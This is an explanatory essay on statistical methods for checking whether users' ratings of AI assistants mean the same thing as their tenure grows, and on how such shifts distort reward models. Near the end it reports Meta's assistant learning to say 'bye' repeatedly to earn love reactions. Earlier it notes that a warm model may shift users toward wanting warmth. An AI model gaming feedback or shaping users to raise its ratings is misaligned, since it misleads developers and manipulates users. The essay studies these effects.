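Response shifts make it harder to measure a drug's effect in a trial, but Verdam and colleagues point out that they can often be a benefit of treatment or time. A patient who learns to care less about running and more about friends has adapted well, and adjusting her later answers to fit her old priorities would hide that.

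The case for keeping the change is stronger for preference ratings, because the developer usually wants to know what people prefer. If Ana now cares more about accuracy, her later ratings correctly reflect that. The decomposition multiplies the rise in approval by the loading from week one, much as an inflation figure may use last year's shopping basket. With the loading from month twelve, the same rise adds 3 points to the engagement rating instead of 5. Neither figure is wrong, but a developer choosing a model for today's long-term users has little reason to prefer the old loading.

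A loading can also change when priorities haven't. The loading describes how closely an answer follows approval, not how much a quality contributes to approval, which is its priority. A change in priority can change the loading. Suppose people vary equally and independently in how warm and how accurate they find the responses, and accuracy goes from one quarter to three quarters of their overall judgement, as it did for Ana. The accuracy rating then rises by 1.2 points for each point of overall judgement, up from 0.4. But a loading can also shrink because most ratings have reached 100 and can't go higher, or because people have stopped thinking about the question.

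A real change in preference may still be a poor target for training if the system caused it. In the month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. People who had talked to a warm model scored about 6 points higher than people who had talked to a cool one, after adjustment for their pre-trial answers. A companion study with a single conversation detected no such difference a month later. If a warm model leads people to want more warmth, a developer who trains on their later ratings will reward the model for having changed its users. An invariance test can't distinguish this kind of change from one that occurs because people have learned from experience which answers are reliable. To distinguish them, the developer would need to randomise which model people use, as this trial did.

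### Letting loadings and intercepts vary with tenure

Real users don't all answer in week one and month twelve. They may answer in week 3, week 17 or week 80, and grouping them into "new" and "long-term" discards most of this information. *Moderated nonlinear factor analysis*, a method that Daniel Bauer and Andrea Hussong introduced in 2009, lets the loadings and intercepts vary smoothly with a background variable such as tenure. For one question and a user with tenure *t*, the equation becomes

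$$\text{answer} = \big[\tau_0+\tau_1 f(t)\big] + \big[\lambda_0+\lambda_1 f(t)\big]\times\text{approval} + \text{error}$$

The function *f* describes the shape of the change. If τ₁ and λ₁ are both zero, the question works the same way at every tenure. The average and variance of approval can also vary with tenure, so the developer must hold at least one question constant as an anchor.

The choice of shape can matter a great deal. Suppose the intercept for "engaging" falls by 4 points between week 1 and week 52. If it falls by the same amount each time tenure doubles (0.7 points), it has fallen by 1.4 points by week 4, compared with only 0.2 points if it falls in a straight line. A month-long study would have a fair chance of detecting the first pattern but almost no chance of detecting the second, so a developer should compare several shapes before extrapolating from early data.

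The developer can add exposure to the same equations and check whether an intercept follows the number of sessions more closely than the number of weeks. The developer still can't separate the straight-line effects of tenure, joining date and calendar date. The basic method also treats every row of data as a different person, so if users answer several times, the developer must either model the correlations between each person's answers or analyse one randomly chosen occasion per person.

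Health researchers have studied a related problem called response shift. King-Kallimanis, Oort and colleagues (2011) looked for it in people with multiple sclerosis in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shift in performance*. One of their two analyses treated the measurement occasions as random rather than fixed, which is closer to how users of a product give ratings.

### Asking people to rate the past again

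Models that follow people over time still miss a user who becomes equally strict on every question. Two kinds of extra question can help.

In a *then-test*, people re-rate their earlier state by their present standards, as the pain patient did when he revised his earlier score. In month twelve, Ana would re-rate the lease explanation that she gave 80 in week one. If she now gives both that explanation and the new one 70, the then-test estimate is −10 points for the change in her standards and zero for the change in value.

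The then-test is weak because people remember their past badly. They tend to infer it from how they feel now and what they believe has changed. A user who thinks she has become a shrewd judge of chatbots may decide that she was easily impressed at first, whether or not she was. Health researchers have also found shifts with the then-test in patients for whom the structural equation method showed none.

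A developer has an advantage over a hospital because it can show Ana the original explanation, so she doesn't have to remember what the assistant wrote. She still has to remember how much she needed it. If the developer asks how good the explanation is now, she may give 70 because she already knows the law. She could also give 70 because her standards have risen, so the rating doesn't show which change occurred. If the developer asks how good the explanation was for her at the time, she has to reconstruct what she knew a year ago. The developer can estimate part of the bias by asking a subgroup to look back after only a week. A large revision that soon probably comes from the act of looking back and not from a new standard.

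*Anchoring vignettes* are fixed examples that everyone rates. The developer uses those ratings to work out how each person uses the scale, without asking anyone about the past. Suppose Ana gives a mediocre saved response 60 in week one and 50 in month twelve. Over the same period, her rating of her own assistant's responses falls from 80 to 70. If the saved response is still as good as it was in week one, her stricter standards explain the whole fall in her ratings of the assistant.

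This inference holds only if people judge the vignettes by the same standard as their own conversations and notice the same qualities in a vignette each time. But people may judge a stranger's conversation more harshly than one in which the assistant helped them. An experienced user may also notice an invented legal citation that she missed in week one, and lower her rating without having become stricter.

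Using vignettes both with and without errors can partly separate these possibilities. If Ana rates every saved response lower, including those without errors, she has more likely become stricter in general. If she lowers her ratings only for responses with errors, she has probably become better at spotting mistakes. People who see the same vignettes twice may also remember them, which could affect their second ratings. To avoid this, the developer can prepare two matched sets and randomly decide which one each person rates first, so that nobody repeats a response and any difference between the sets averages out.

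### Running the test on the month-long trial

In the trial with warm and cool models, Kirk and colleagues analysed liking, engagingness and helpfulness separately. Their regression gave each participant their own starting level and trend, which accounts for people who rate everything generously. It had no loadings or intercepts linking the three questions to a latent variable, so any change in how people used a question became part of that question's trend. Kirk and colleagues report no invariance test in the main text.

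A researcher could run such a test by comparing the first session with the twentieth. The data would have six columns, one for each of the three questions in each session, and cover about 1,800 people. Three questions from one session can't test the model, but adding a second session gives six covariances between each question in the first session and the *other* questions in the twentieth. Given the loadings, these covariances depend on only one more number, the correlation between approval in the two sessions, which leaves five degrees of freedom. Requiring equal loadings across sessions adds two more, and requiring equal intercepts adds another two.

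If the researcher also required loadings and intercepts to be equal between people with warm and cool models, the statistical model should fit poorly, unless helpfulness ratings hardly reflect approval. With one latent variable for approval, and the same loadings and intercepts in both groups throughout the month, a narrowing gap in approval would narrow the gaps in engagingness and helpfulness in proportion to their loadings. But the gap in engagingness narrowed over the month, while the gap in helpfulness stayed close to zero.

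If the researcher then used helpfulness as the anchor, approval would barely differ between the models, and the engagingness intercept would have moved. Oort's procedure would classify this as recalibration, while Kirk and colleagues describe it as habituation to charm. The three sliders aren't enough to decide between these interpretations. Charm and usefulness may be two different latent variables, but two questions for one and a single question for the other are too few to test that properly.

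The trial could easily have included vignettes. In an earlier calibration study, Kirk and colleagues had 297 people rate pre-written conversations that varied in warmth. If the main trial's participants had rated a few of these at the start and end of the month, the researchers could have checked whether people who used warm models had raised their standard for what counts as engaging.

The analysis of the weekly questions comes closer to a measurement check. Three of the questions asked whether people felt connected to the AI, thought it was aware of their thoughts and feelings, and felt that it really understood them. The answers correlated at 0.73 to 0.79. Kirk and colleagues combined them after testing whether the experimental treatments affected each question equally, and let the effects differ where the data required it. This test can reveal whether a warm model affects answers to one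 question differently from the others, but it doesn't show whether the questions kept the same loadings and intercepts from week to week.

To measure wellbeing, the researchers asked participants 23 questions about loneliness, anxiety, depression and related matters before and after the month. They used the first set of answers to identify two latent variables, emotional health and social health, and scored the second set with the same loadings. A difference in scores therefore can't come from a new formula, but the method assumes that the questions still reflected emotional and social health in the same way. Because participants were randomly assigned to warm or cool models, a shift in how the questions reflected health would cancel out in the comparison if it affected both groups equally. A shift that only the warm models caused might still hide a real effect or create a false one.

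### A five-question AI scale in Finland

The nearest published test over time measured people's confidence in learning to use AI, not their ratings of its responses. *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, by Oksanen, Osma and colleagues, presents a five-statement scale called AILRSE-5. People rate statements such as "I'm confident in my ability to understand how new AI technologies work" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In Finland, 2,109 workers answered in August and September 2024, and 1,680 answered in a second wave between February and April 2025.

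The scale passed all four levels. As the researchers added constraints, the comparative fit index stayed at .994 and the root mean square error of approximation improved from .047 to .039. Oksanen and colleagues concluded that the scale had strict invariance over time. The chi-squared test provided weak evidence against this when they made the intercepts equal (p = .048).

That warning may reflect a real change in average confidence rather than a change in the intercepts. Making five intercepts equal should add four degrees of freedom, because the latent average on the second occasion becomes free to change, but the published models add five. The researchers apparently kept average confidence equal as well, so a change in it could affect the test result. The average total score did fall slightly between the waves, from 23.1 to 22.8 on a scale of 5 to 35. The researchers' comparison of 12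 countries adds the expected number of degrees of freedom, so the extra constraint seems to affect only the analysis over time.

This is good evidence that answers to none of the five statements shifted relative to the others over about half a year. It's much weaker evidence that people's standards stayed the same, because all five statements begin with "I'm confident in my ability to". If workers had come to expect more of themselves before calling themselves confident, they would probably have lowered all five answers together, and the test would not have detected the change. The same would be true if "new AI technologies" had come to mean something harder to learn.

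Dropout may also have influenced the result. The average age rose from 42.6 to 44.3 between waves only half a year apart, so younger workers were probably more likely to drop out. The researchers also compared responses by survey date rather than by length of use, and each wave mixed people who used AI every day with people who never did. To study the effect of length of use, they could record when each person began using AI and let the loadings and intercepts vary with the time since then.

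## Testing thumbs and pairwise choices

A single click has no other questions to compare it with, but if many users judge the same saved responses, each response can serve as a question. Twelve responses, each rated thumbs up or down, make a twelve-question test, and the developer can check whether any response works differently for new and long-term users. Everyone in the study must press one of the two buttons, so the results don't depend on who chooses to click, as results from usage logs do.

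### Comparing users who approve equally often

A response shows differential item functioning if new and long-term users judge it differently even though they are equal on the construct being measured. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, points out that a difference in the raw answers is not enough to show this. Long-term users may approve of one response less often only because they approve of everything less often.

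The logistic test deals with this by comparing users who gave the same total number of thumbs up. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a thumbs up divided by the chance of a thumbs down. Log-odds of 0 mean 50% approval, and log-odds of 1 mean 73%. For one response, the developer fits

$$\text{log-odds} = b_0 + b_1 s + b_2 g + b_3\, s g$$

Here *s* is the user's total, rescaled so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and *g* is 0 for new users and 1 for long-term users. The developer then fits the equation again without the last two terms. If the full equation fits significantly better, the response works differently for the two groups. *Exploring differential item functioning in the SF-36* uses this comparison, which Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed in 1990.

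Suppose that among users with an average total, a warm response gets 73% approval from new users and 50% from long-term users. The difference can take two forms:

| User's total | New users | Long-term users, uniform case | Long-term users, non-uniform case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One standard deviation below average | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Average | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| One standard deviation above average | 88% | 73% | 88% |

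In the uniform case, b₂ is −1 and b₃ is 0, so long-term users' log-odds are lower by 1 in every row. In the non-uniform case, b₃ is 1, so the gap is widest among users who rarely approve of anything, disappears at one standard deviation above average, and reverses beyond that. A developer could correct long-term users' approval by a fixed amount in the uniform case, but a fixed correction would be wrong for most users in the non-uniform case.

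*Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* recommends including at least 200 people per group and applying a criterion for the size of a difference as well as a test of its significance. With twelve responses to test, the developer should also divide the usual 5% significance level by twelve to limit false alarms, which makes small differences harder to detect. A test with 200 people per group could then reliably detect the 23-point gap in the example, but not a gap much below 18 points. With 840 per group, the limit is about 9 points.

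A single total can also be a poor way to match people. If six responses are warm and six are accurate, two users with a total of six may differ completely, one having approved of only the warm responses and the other of only the accurate ones. Chen and Jin (2018), in *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data*, propose matching on all the subtotals instead. But if long-term users have lost their taste for warmth, matching on the warm subtotal hides that change, because it compares only people who like warm responses equally, so it is worth running the test both ways. If the warm responses show a difference between new and long-term users when they are matched on the total but not when they are matched on the subtotals, the change concerns warmth in general and not one badly chosen response.

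### When every response falls together

Suppose long-term users' log-odds of giving a thumbs-up are lower than new users' by 1 on all twelve responses. The logistic test would not detect this difference, because it compares long-term users with new users who have equally low totals.

Tests on several rating questions also can't distinguish a difference in average approval from an equal shift on every response. Let β be the difference between the groups' average approval, and γ the extra shift for a particular response. If all the loadings are 1, long-term users' log-odds on that response differ from new users' by β + γ. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) shows that adding any number to β and subtracting it from every γ leaves the model's predictions unchanged. For example, if long-term users' log-odds are lower by 1 on every response, the data fit β = −1 with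 no shifts, β = 0 with a shift of −1 on every response, and anything in between. With at least three responses and large groups, this is the only ambiguity in the model, so one anchor (a response known to have no shift) is enough to resolve it.

But there are two kinds of anchor, which lead to opposite conclusions. In an exam, an anchor is a question that works the same way for both groups, so a lower score on it shows lower ability. For thumbs, the developer might instead know that a response is worth the same to both groups. If that response gets 73% approval from new users and 50% from long-term users, then long-term users grade more strictly, and the developer can correct for this by adding 1 to their log-odds of approval on the other responses. If the developer assumed instead that both groups grade the response equally strictly, the same gap would mean that long-term users value it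 less. The developer can't tell from the thumbs alone which assumption is right.

Comparisons between responses don't need an anchor. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) describes a method by Timo Bechger and Gunter Maris that relies on this. If the log-odds of a thumbs-up fall from 1 to 0 for a warm response and from 1 to 0.8 for an accurate one, the warm response has lost 0.8 relative to the accurate one, regardless of how much stricter or less satisfied long-term users have become.

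Matching on totals can also make unchanged responses appear to have changed. Suppose six warm responses fall by 1 and six accurate ones stay the same. The average fall is 0.5, so after matching, the warm responses look about 0.5 too low and the accurate ones about 0.5 too high. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* explains that the total is a good basis for matching only if no item works differently or the differences cancel out. The usual remedy, purification, removes the suspect responses from the total and repeats the test until the list of suspects stops changing. That works well when one or two responses have shifted, but in this example half have, so there is no unchanged majority to match on.

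### Giving each user a severity

In the study design described earlier, each participant sees one of two versions of the response to every prompt. Raw totals then depend partly on which versions a person happened to get. A Rasch model avoids this problem by estimating the responses and the users together:

$$\text{log-odds of a thumbs up} = \text{quality of the response} - \text{severity of the user}$$

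A response with quality 1 gets a thumbs up from a user of severity 0 with probability 73%, and from a user of severity 1 with probability 50%. The many-facet version adds terms for other influences, such as the question asked. For graded answers, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side of the equation is the log-odds that a rater chooses category *k* rather than the one below it. The right side contains the score of the thing rated (θ), the difficulty of the question (δ), the severity of the rater (α) and the threshold for that category (τ).

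This model does not solve the anchor problem, because it assumes that a response has the same quality for everyone. If long-term users approve of every response less often, the model attributes the whole drop to their severity. The factor model for several rating questions would attribute a similar drop to lower approval. A developer could run both models on the same people and get contradictory answers that each appear certain, though neither had been tested against the data.

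The model is still useful for measuring how much the groups differ and finding responses that depart from the general pattern. It can't measure one person's severity precisely. With twelve thumbs ratings, the standard error is about 0.6, so Ana's severity could rise by a full unit without the developer being able to tell. Group averages are far more precise. If users' severities have a standard deviation of 1, a study with 840 people per group could reliably detect a difference of 0.16 between the averages, which would lower 73% approval to about 70%.

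### Uses in AI evaluation

Researchers have recently applied these methods to AI systems, though usually with language models as the test-takers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for benchmark questions that work differently when translated from English. In MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, 48% of the tested questions did so on average. The mean shift in difficulty was 1.14 log-odds after correction with anchors, so the shift of 1 in the thumbs example would not be unusual there.

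Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate the hatefulness of social media comments, using a ten-question questionnaire that 11,143 people had already answered about some 50,000 comments. They first estimated the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties from the human answers, then held these fixed and estimated each model's severity. All nine models were less severe than the median human, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. A developer could compare new and long-term users the same way, by estimating the quality of the saved responses from new users' thumbs, holding those estimates fixed, and then estimating long-term users' severity.

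Adding interactions, which let a rater's severity depend on the question or on the group a comment targeted, gave more informative results. Severity differed significantly from the model's general level in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, and in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group. A single correction for each rater would have missed all of these differences. The equivalent step for new and long-term users is to let the difference in their severity vary between warm and accurate responses.

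Agreement between the raters did not guarantee a sound scale. The models agreed well on the question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was .76), but their thresholds for its answer categories were out of order.

In *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), veterinarians and veterinary students rated from 1 to 5 how much harm each of 4,068 AI-written claims could do if it were wrong. Three people rated each claim, and their agreement was only moderate (alpha was .47). The researchers used a many-facet Rasch model to estimate how sensitive each rater was to harm and to combine the ratings. None of these studies groups people by how long they have used AI systems.

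### Severity that drifts

The standard many-facet model gives each rater one severity for the whole study. To study tenure, the developer can give each person separate severities for week one and month twelve, or let severity vary smoothly with time. The saved responses make severities comparable across occasions, as long as the responses' value to the users hasn't changed. If it has, the estimated drift in severity includes that change.

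Severity can also change within a single session. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lets a rater's severity depend on the quality of the previous item they rated. If severity rises by 0.3 for each unit of quality, a response that normally gets 73% approval gets 60% after one with quality 2. The model also lets raters become better or worse at telling good from bad during the session, which could reflect warming up or fatigue. A developer should therefore randomise the order of the responses separately for each person. Otherwise, a difference in how quickly newcomers and long-term users warm up could look like disagreement about the responses shown first.

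Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for a different kind of change. They suggest that paid annotators who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If 20% of judgements come from annotators in this state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the validating response, the overall preference shifts by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not reduce this shift.

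Shared conditions also make the data less informative than they look. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. The 3-point shift stays the same but becomes much harder to measure. The same could apply to users who joined in the same month, because they started with the same model version and read the same news. The sample sizes given earlier assume independent people, so a developer should recruit from many joining months rather than just two.

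The audit uses available data, such as the share of sensitive prompts an annotator has recently seen, session length and sudden changes after a new rubric. A trend that disappears once the analyst controls for topic, model version and rubric would count against the hypothesis. The prediction most relevant to tenure is that the preference for validation grows with cumulative exposure to such content. Testing it requires records that only developers and their contractors hold, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no rater data. Their proposed pilot measures response style in three versions of an open model, so even a positive result couldn't show that any rater had changed. The framework is a reasonable list of things to check, but there is no evidence yet that the effect exists.

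### From two thumbs to one choice

Under the Rasch model, there is a way to remove severity altogether. Take users who gave a thumbs up to exactly one of two responses, A and B. The probability that they approved of A is

$$P(\text{A only} \mid \text{exactly one thumbs up}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_A-q_B)}}$$

where *q* is a response's quality. Severity has dropped out, and what remains is the Bradley–Terry formula. If A has quality 1 and B has quality 0, 73% of these users approved of A, whether they are strict or lenient. The cost is that users who approved of both or neither contribute nothing.

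A direct choice between A and B works the same way but uses everyone's answers. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, note that researchers can also convert rankings and numerical ratings into choices. A developer who has slider scores for saved responses can therefore use the methods below by treating the response a person scored higher as their choice.

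### Choice consistency times preference weights

Strictness cancels in a choice, but choices have an ambiguity of their own. Suppose people compare responses on warmth and accuracy, and that trained raters have already scored both qualities. Then

$$\text{log-odds of choosing A} = \lambda\,(w_{\text{warm}}\,\Delta_{\text{warm}} + w_{\text{acc}}\,\Delta_{\text{acc}})$$

Each Δ is how much higher A scores than B on that quality, each *w* is the weight people give that quality, and λ is how consistently a person chooses. A careless or uncertain person has a low λ, so their choices are close to random even if they care about the same things as everyone else.

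We can estimate only the products of λ and the weights from the choices, because doubling λ and halving both weights leaves every probability the same. Researchers often say that they set λ to 1. Hess and Rose note in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this is just another way of saying that only the product can be estimated. Estimated weights that differ between new and long-term users may therefore reflect different priorities, different consistency or both.

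Suppose new users' estimated weights are 1.0 for warmth and 1.0 for accuracy. If long-term users' are 1.5 and 1.5, the ratio is the same, so their priorities match and their choices are steadier. If long-term users' are 0.5 and 1.5, accuracy now counts three times as much as warmth, and no change in consistency alone could produce that. The table gives the share of users who choose A from three pairs in which A is warmer by 1:

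| Accuracy of B compared with A | New users (1.0, 1.0) | Steadier choices (1.5, 1.5) | Changed priorities (0.5, 1.5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Higher by 0.8 | 55% | 57% | 33% |
| Equal | 73% | 82% | 62% |
| Higher by 1.5 | 38% | 32% | 15% |

Steadier choices move every share further from 50%, so the majority never switches sides. Changed priorities can reverse it, as in the first row.

One pair is not enough to distinguish these patterns. Weights of 1.1 and 1.0, a slight change in priorities, would also give the 57% in the first row, but they would give 40% in the last row instead of 32%. The developer therefore needs pairs with different combinations of warmth and accuracy. If the accurate responses in the study were always cold, the developer could not tell the two weights apart.

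### The Swait–Louviere test

Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, gave marketing researchers a way to test priorities and consistency separately. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*, set out the procedure. For new and long-term users, it would go as follows:

1. Fit a separate choice model to each group and add the two log-likelihoods, which measure how well the models predict the choices. Call the sum L₁.
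2. Fit one model to both groups with the same weights, but multiply all the quality differences shown to long-term users by a number μ. Try different values of μ and keep the one that fits best. Call this log-likelihood L₂. The chosen μ is long-term users' consistency relative to new users'.
3. Compare 2(L₁ − L₂) with a chi-squared distribution. A large value means that no single μ can reconcile the two sets of weights, so the groups differ in more than consistency.
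4. If step 3 finds no such difference, fit the shared model again with μ fixed at 1 and call the result L₃. A large value of 2(L₂ − L₃), with one degree of freedom, means that the groups differ in consistency.

With K weights, the separate models have 2K parameters and the shared model has K + 1, so the test in step 3 has K − 1 degrees of freedom. The example has two weights, so its test has one degree of freedom. With only one weight, the test would be impossible because some μ would always make the groups match.

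The order of the steps matters because μ has no clear meaning unless the weights are proportional. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* compared choices in South Africa and Zimbabwe and rejected equal preferences at the first stage, with a chi-squared statistic of 44.47. The researchers therefore could not test for a difference in consistency, and they modelled the two countries separately.

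For the three pairs in the table, if all choices are independent, the test needs about 50 choices per pair from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the changed priorities. It needs about 270 to have the same chance of detecting the steadier choices. A small study could therefore easily miss a 50% rise in consistency, so passing step 4 would be weak evidence that the groups are equally consistent.

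*Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* applied the same idea to early and late choices within one survey. It compared a model in which only consistency could change with separate models for the first, middle and last parts. A developer could compare week one with month twelve instead. Because choices by the same person are not independent, the usual chi-squared threshold may be wrong. Repeatedly resampling people, keeping each person's choices together, gives a safer threshold.

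### What a rejection could mean

Hensher and colleagues reported in 1999 that more than a dozen tests of proportional weights had produced few serious rejections. They concluded that differences in consistency explain much of what other researchers had taken for differences in preference. Two of the three researchers had devised the test, and many of their examples compare different ways of asking about travel, holidays or freight. These findings are a good reason to check consistency before concluding that users' priorities have changed, but they are weak evidence about whether a year with an AI assistant changes those priorities.

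Hensher and colleagues give an example of a large difference in consistency, from a study that compared people's real choices of train or car between Dutch cities with their stated preferences in a survey. The weights were proportional, but consistency in the survey was only 0.27 times that in the real choices. Hensher and colleagues say this makes the survey's error variance about four times larger, but by their formula the standard deviation is about four times larger and the variance nearly 14 times larger. If choices between AI responses behave similarly, a developer should not compare newcomers' choices in a paid study with long-term users' choices in the product.

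The test also assumes that everyone in a group has the same weights. Suppose half of long-term users care only about warmth and half care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 2. In the first pair, 88% of the warmth half and 17% of the accuracy half choose A. The average of 52% looks like near-indifference, although almost everyone has a clear preference. Hess and Rose accept comparisons of consistency between measured groups, such as new and long-term users, but warn that these comparisons can also reflect differences in weights that the model leaves out. More complicated models with random weights and random consistency do not remove the problem, because any gain in fit may come only from their more flexible distributions.

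A rejection at step 3 doesn't prove that priorities changed, either. Hensher and colleagues list other possible causes, including differences in the available options and in how people decide. Long-term users may also have become better at noticing errors in AI responses. Their choices would then follow the accuracy scores more closely, which would raise the estimated weight on accuracy even if they cared about it no more than before. To check this, the developer could mark the errors for a random half of each group. If new and long-term users choose alike when the errors are marked, the difference was in what they noticed.

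The model also needs a constant for any habit of picking the response on the left. Randomising which response appears on the left keeps this habit from distorting the weights. Such constants reflect influences other than the measured qualities, so Hensher and colleagues leave them out of the test.

### Which explanations each kind of click can separate

Using saved responses rules out model updates as an explanation for either kind of feedback. The other explanations leave these patterns:

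| Change in long-term users | Thumbs on saved responses | Choices between saved responses |
|---|---|---|
| They value every response less, by the same amount | Log-odds fall equally for every response | No change |
| They grade more strictly | Log-odds fall equally for every response | No change |
| They care more about accuracy and less about warmth | Warm responses lose ground to accurate ones | The ratio of the weights changes |
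| They notice more errors | Responses with errors lose ground | The weight on accuracy rises |
| They understand "good" or "better" differently | Some responses gain ground on others | The ratio of the weights usually changes |
| They judge more consistently | Approval depends more strongly on quality | Every share moves further from 50% |

When two explanations would produce similar patterns of clicks, distinguishing them requires other evidence. Pairwise choices can't distinguish the explanations in the first two rows of the table, because neither changes the choices. If users cared half as much about every difference between responses, their choices would move towards 50%, just as they would if users were careless.

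Collecting thumbs ratings and pairwise choices from the same people narrows the possible explanations for a change in ratings. If approval falls from 73% to 50% for every response while pairwise choices stay the same, users' priorities probably haven't changed. Either users are grading more strictly or every response has lost the same amount of value to them. Asking whether they would use each response as it is could help distinguish these explanations, since users who have only become stricter graders should still be willing to use it.

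## What differences in meaning do to a reward model

How a difference between new and long-term users affects a reward model depends on how the developer turns their feedback into training data. If long-term users differ only in grading more strictly, a model trained on each person's own choices between responses is unaffected, but a model trained on pooled thumbs ratings can rank responses in the wrong order.

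The measurement equation shows why. Write user *i*'s score for response A as

$$s_{iA} = \tau_i + \lambda_i v_{iA} + \text{error}$$

where τ is the user's intercept, λ is the loading and *v* is how good the user finds the response. If the same user also scores B, the difference is

$$s_{iA} - s_{iB} = \lambda_i\,(v_{iA} - v_{iB}) + \text{error}$$

The intercept cancels out of the difference between two scores only if both come from the same period. Ana's intercept fell from 50 in week one to 40 in month twelve, but in both periods she gives 10 more points to a response that she values one unit more. If the developer compares her week-one score for A with her month-twelve score for B, the 10-point drop remains in the difference.

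When different people rate A and B, the developer can compare only averages. With equal loadings,

$$\bar s_A - \bar s_B = (\bar\tau_A - \bar\tau_B) + \lambda\,(\bar v_A - \bar v_B)$$

where the first bracket compares the average intercepts of the people who rated each response. It is zero if both responses went to equally strict people, which random assignment ensures on average. Ordinary product use doesn't.

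### A preference that reverses in the pool

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 warm responses and 1,000 plain ones, and every user presses a thumbs button. New users mostly get warm responses and long-term users mostly get plain ones:

| | Warm responses | Plain responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| New users | 80% approval of 900 | 85% approval of 100 |
| Long-term users | 50% approval of 100 | 55% approval of 900 |
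| Everyone | 77% | 58% |

New and long-term users both approve of plain responses more often than warm ones, by 5 percentage points, but in the pooled data warm responses have the higher approval rate, by 19 points. A yes/no reward model that doesn't distinguish between the groups would score warm responses 0.89 log-odds higher than plain ones. It should score them 0.35 lower for new users and 0.20 lower for long-term users.

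A smaller imbalance can have the same effect. The groups differ by 30 points in how readily they approve, so warm responses get higher overall approval whenever new users' share of the warm ratings exceeds their share of the plain ratings by more than 5/30, or about 17 percentage points. If new users give 60% of the warm ratings and 40% of the plain ones, warm responses get 68% approval and plain ones 67%.

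Differences in leniency harm a reward model when lenient and strict users get different kinds of response to similar prompts. This could happen in a product whose memory feature leads it to write more plainly for long-term users. There is less of a problem if the groups only ask for different things. If new users request more haikus, the reward model can learn that haiku requests get high ratings, but this does little harm because training compares possible responses to the same prompt.

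Meta's reward model for "love" reactions made a related error by crediting the word "bye" for reactions that users gave because a conversation was ending. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, users gave this reaction to only about 0.1% of responses, often to end a conversation warmly. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to receive one. When Meta's team trained its assistant to earn more love reactions, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the most strongly optimised version. That version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user whose message was unclear.

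Differences in who reacts could also mislead a reward model. If new users gave love reactions twice as often as long-term users regardless of style, a style whose audience was 70% new users would receive 31% more of these reactions than one whose audience was 30% new users. That is slightly more than the 28% increase that Meta's most strongly optimised version achieved in a live test.

Meta's data also suggest that people who stay may react differently from the start. Users who "loved" a 10-percentage-point larger share of responses on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. These users may have liked the assistant more, or they may give love reactions more readily. In either case, long-term users would give more love reactions than newcomers even if using the assistant didn't change how anyone reacts.

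### One ranking from two sets of priorities

Changes in priorities affect choices between responses as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. Its examples include a rater's identity and the date of the comparison. How long a rater has used the system is also hidden context if the reward model's input is only the conversation.

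A Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons from users whose ratings mean different things ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons a response wins against the other candidates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Training stops changing a response's score when the model's average predicted win rate for that response equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank responses in the same order as their actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response.

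The Borda count can contradict a direct comparison. Suppose 60% of the feedback comes from new users, who prefer a warm response to an accurate one, and 40% comes from long-term users, who prefer the accurate one. If these are the only candidates, the warm response wins. Now add a weaker version of the accurate response, which everyone likes less than the original. New users still put the warm response first, and long-term users put it last:

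| Response | Wins against warm | Wins against accurate | Wins against weaker accurate | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Warm | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accurate | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Weaker accurate | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If people compare every pair equally often, the reward model now ranks the accurate response first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. It predicts that people will choose that response over the warm one 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates especially relevant to language models, which can easily produce many versions of one answer.

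Differences in meaning also complicate comparisons over time. If a developer trains one reward model on last year's feedback and another on this year's, the two may rank responses differently because users' priorities changed, or because the candidate responses changed while users remained as divided as before. Training both models on the same saved responses rules out the second explanation.

A Borda ranking favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others dislike. This can be a reasonable compromise, but it can neglect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. The majority would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less, and the students who need it lose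 far more than the others gain. Similarly, if most feedback comes from people who find basic explanations tedious, the assistant may stop giving those explanations to newcomers who need them.

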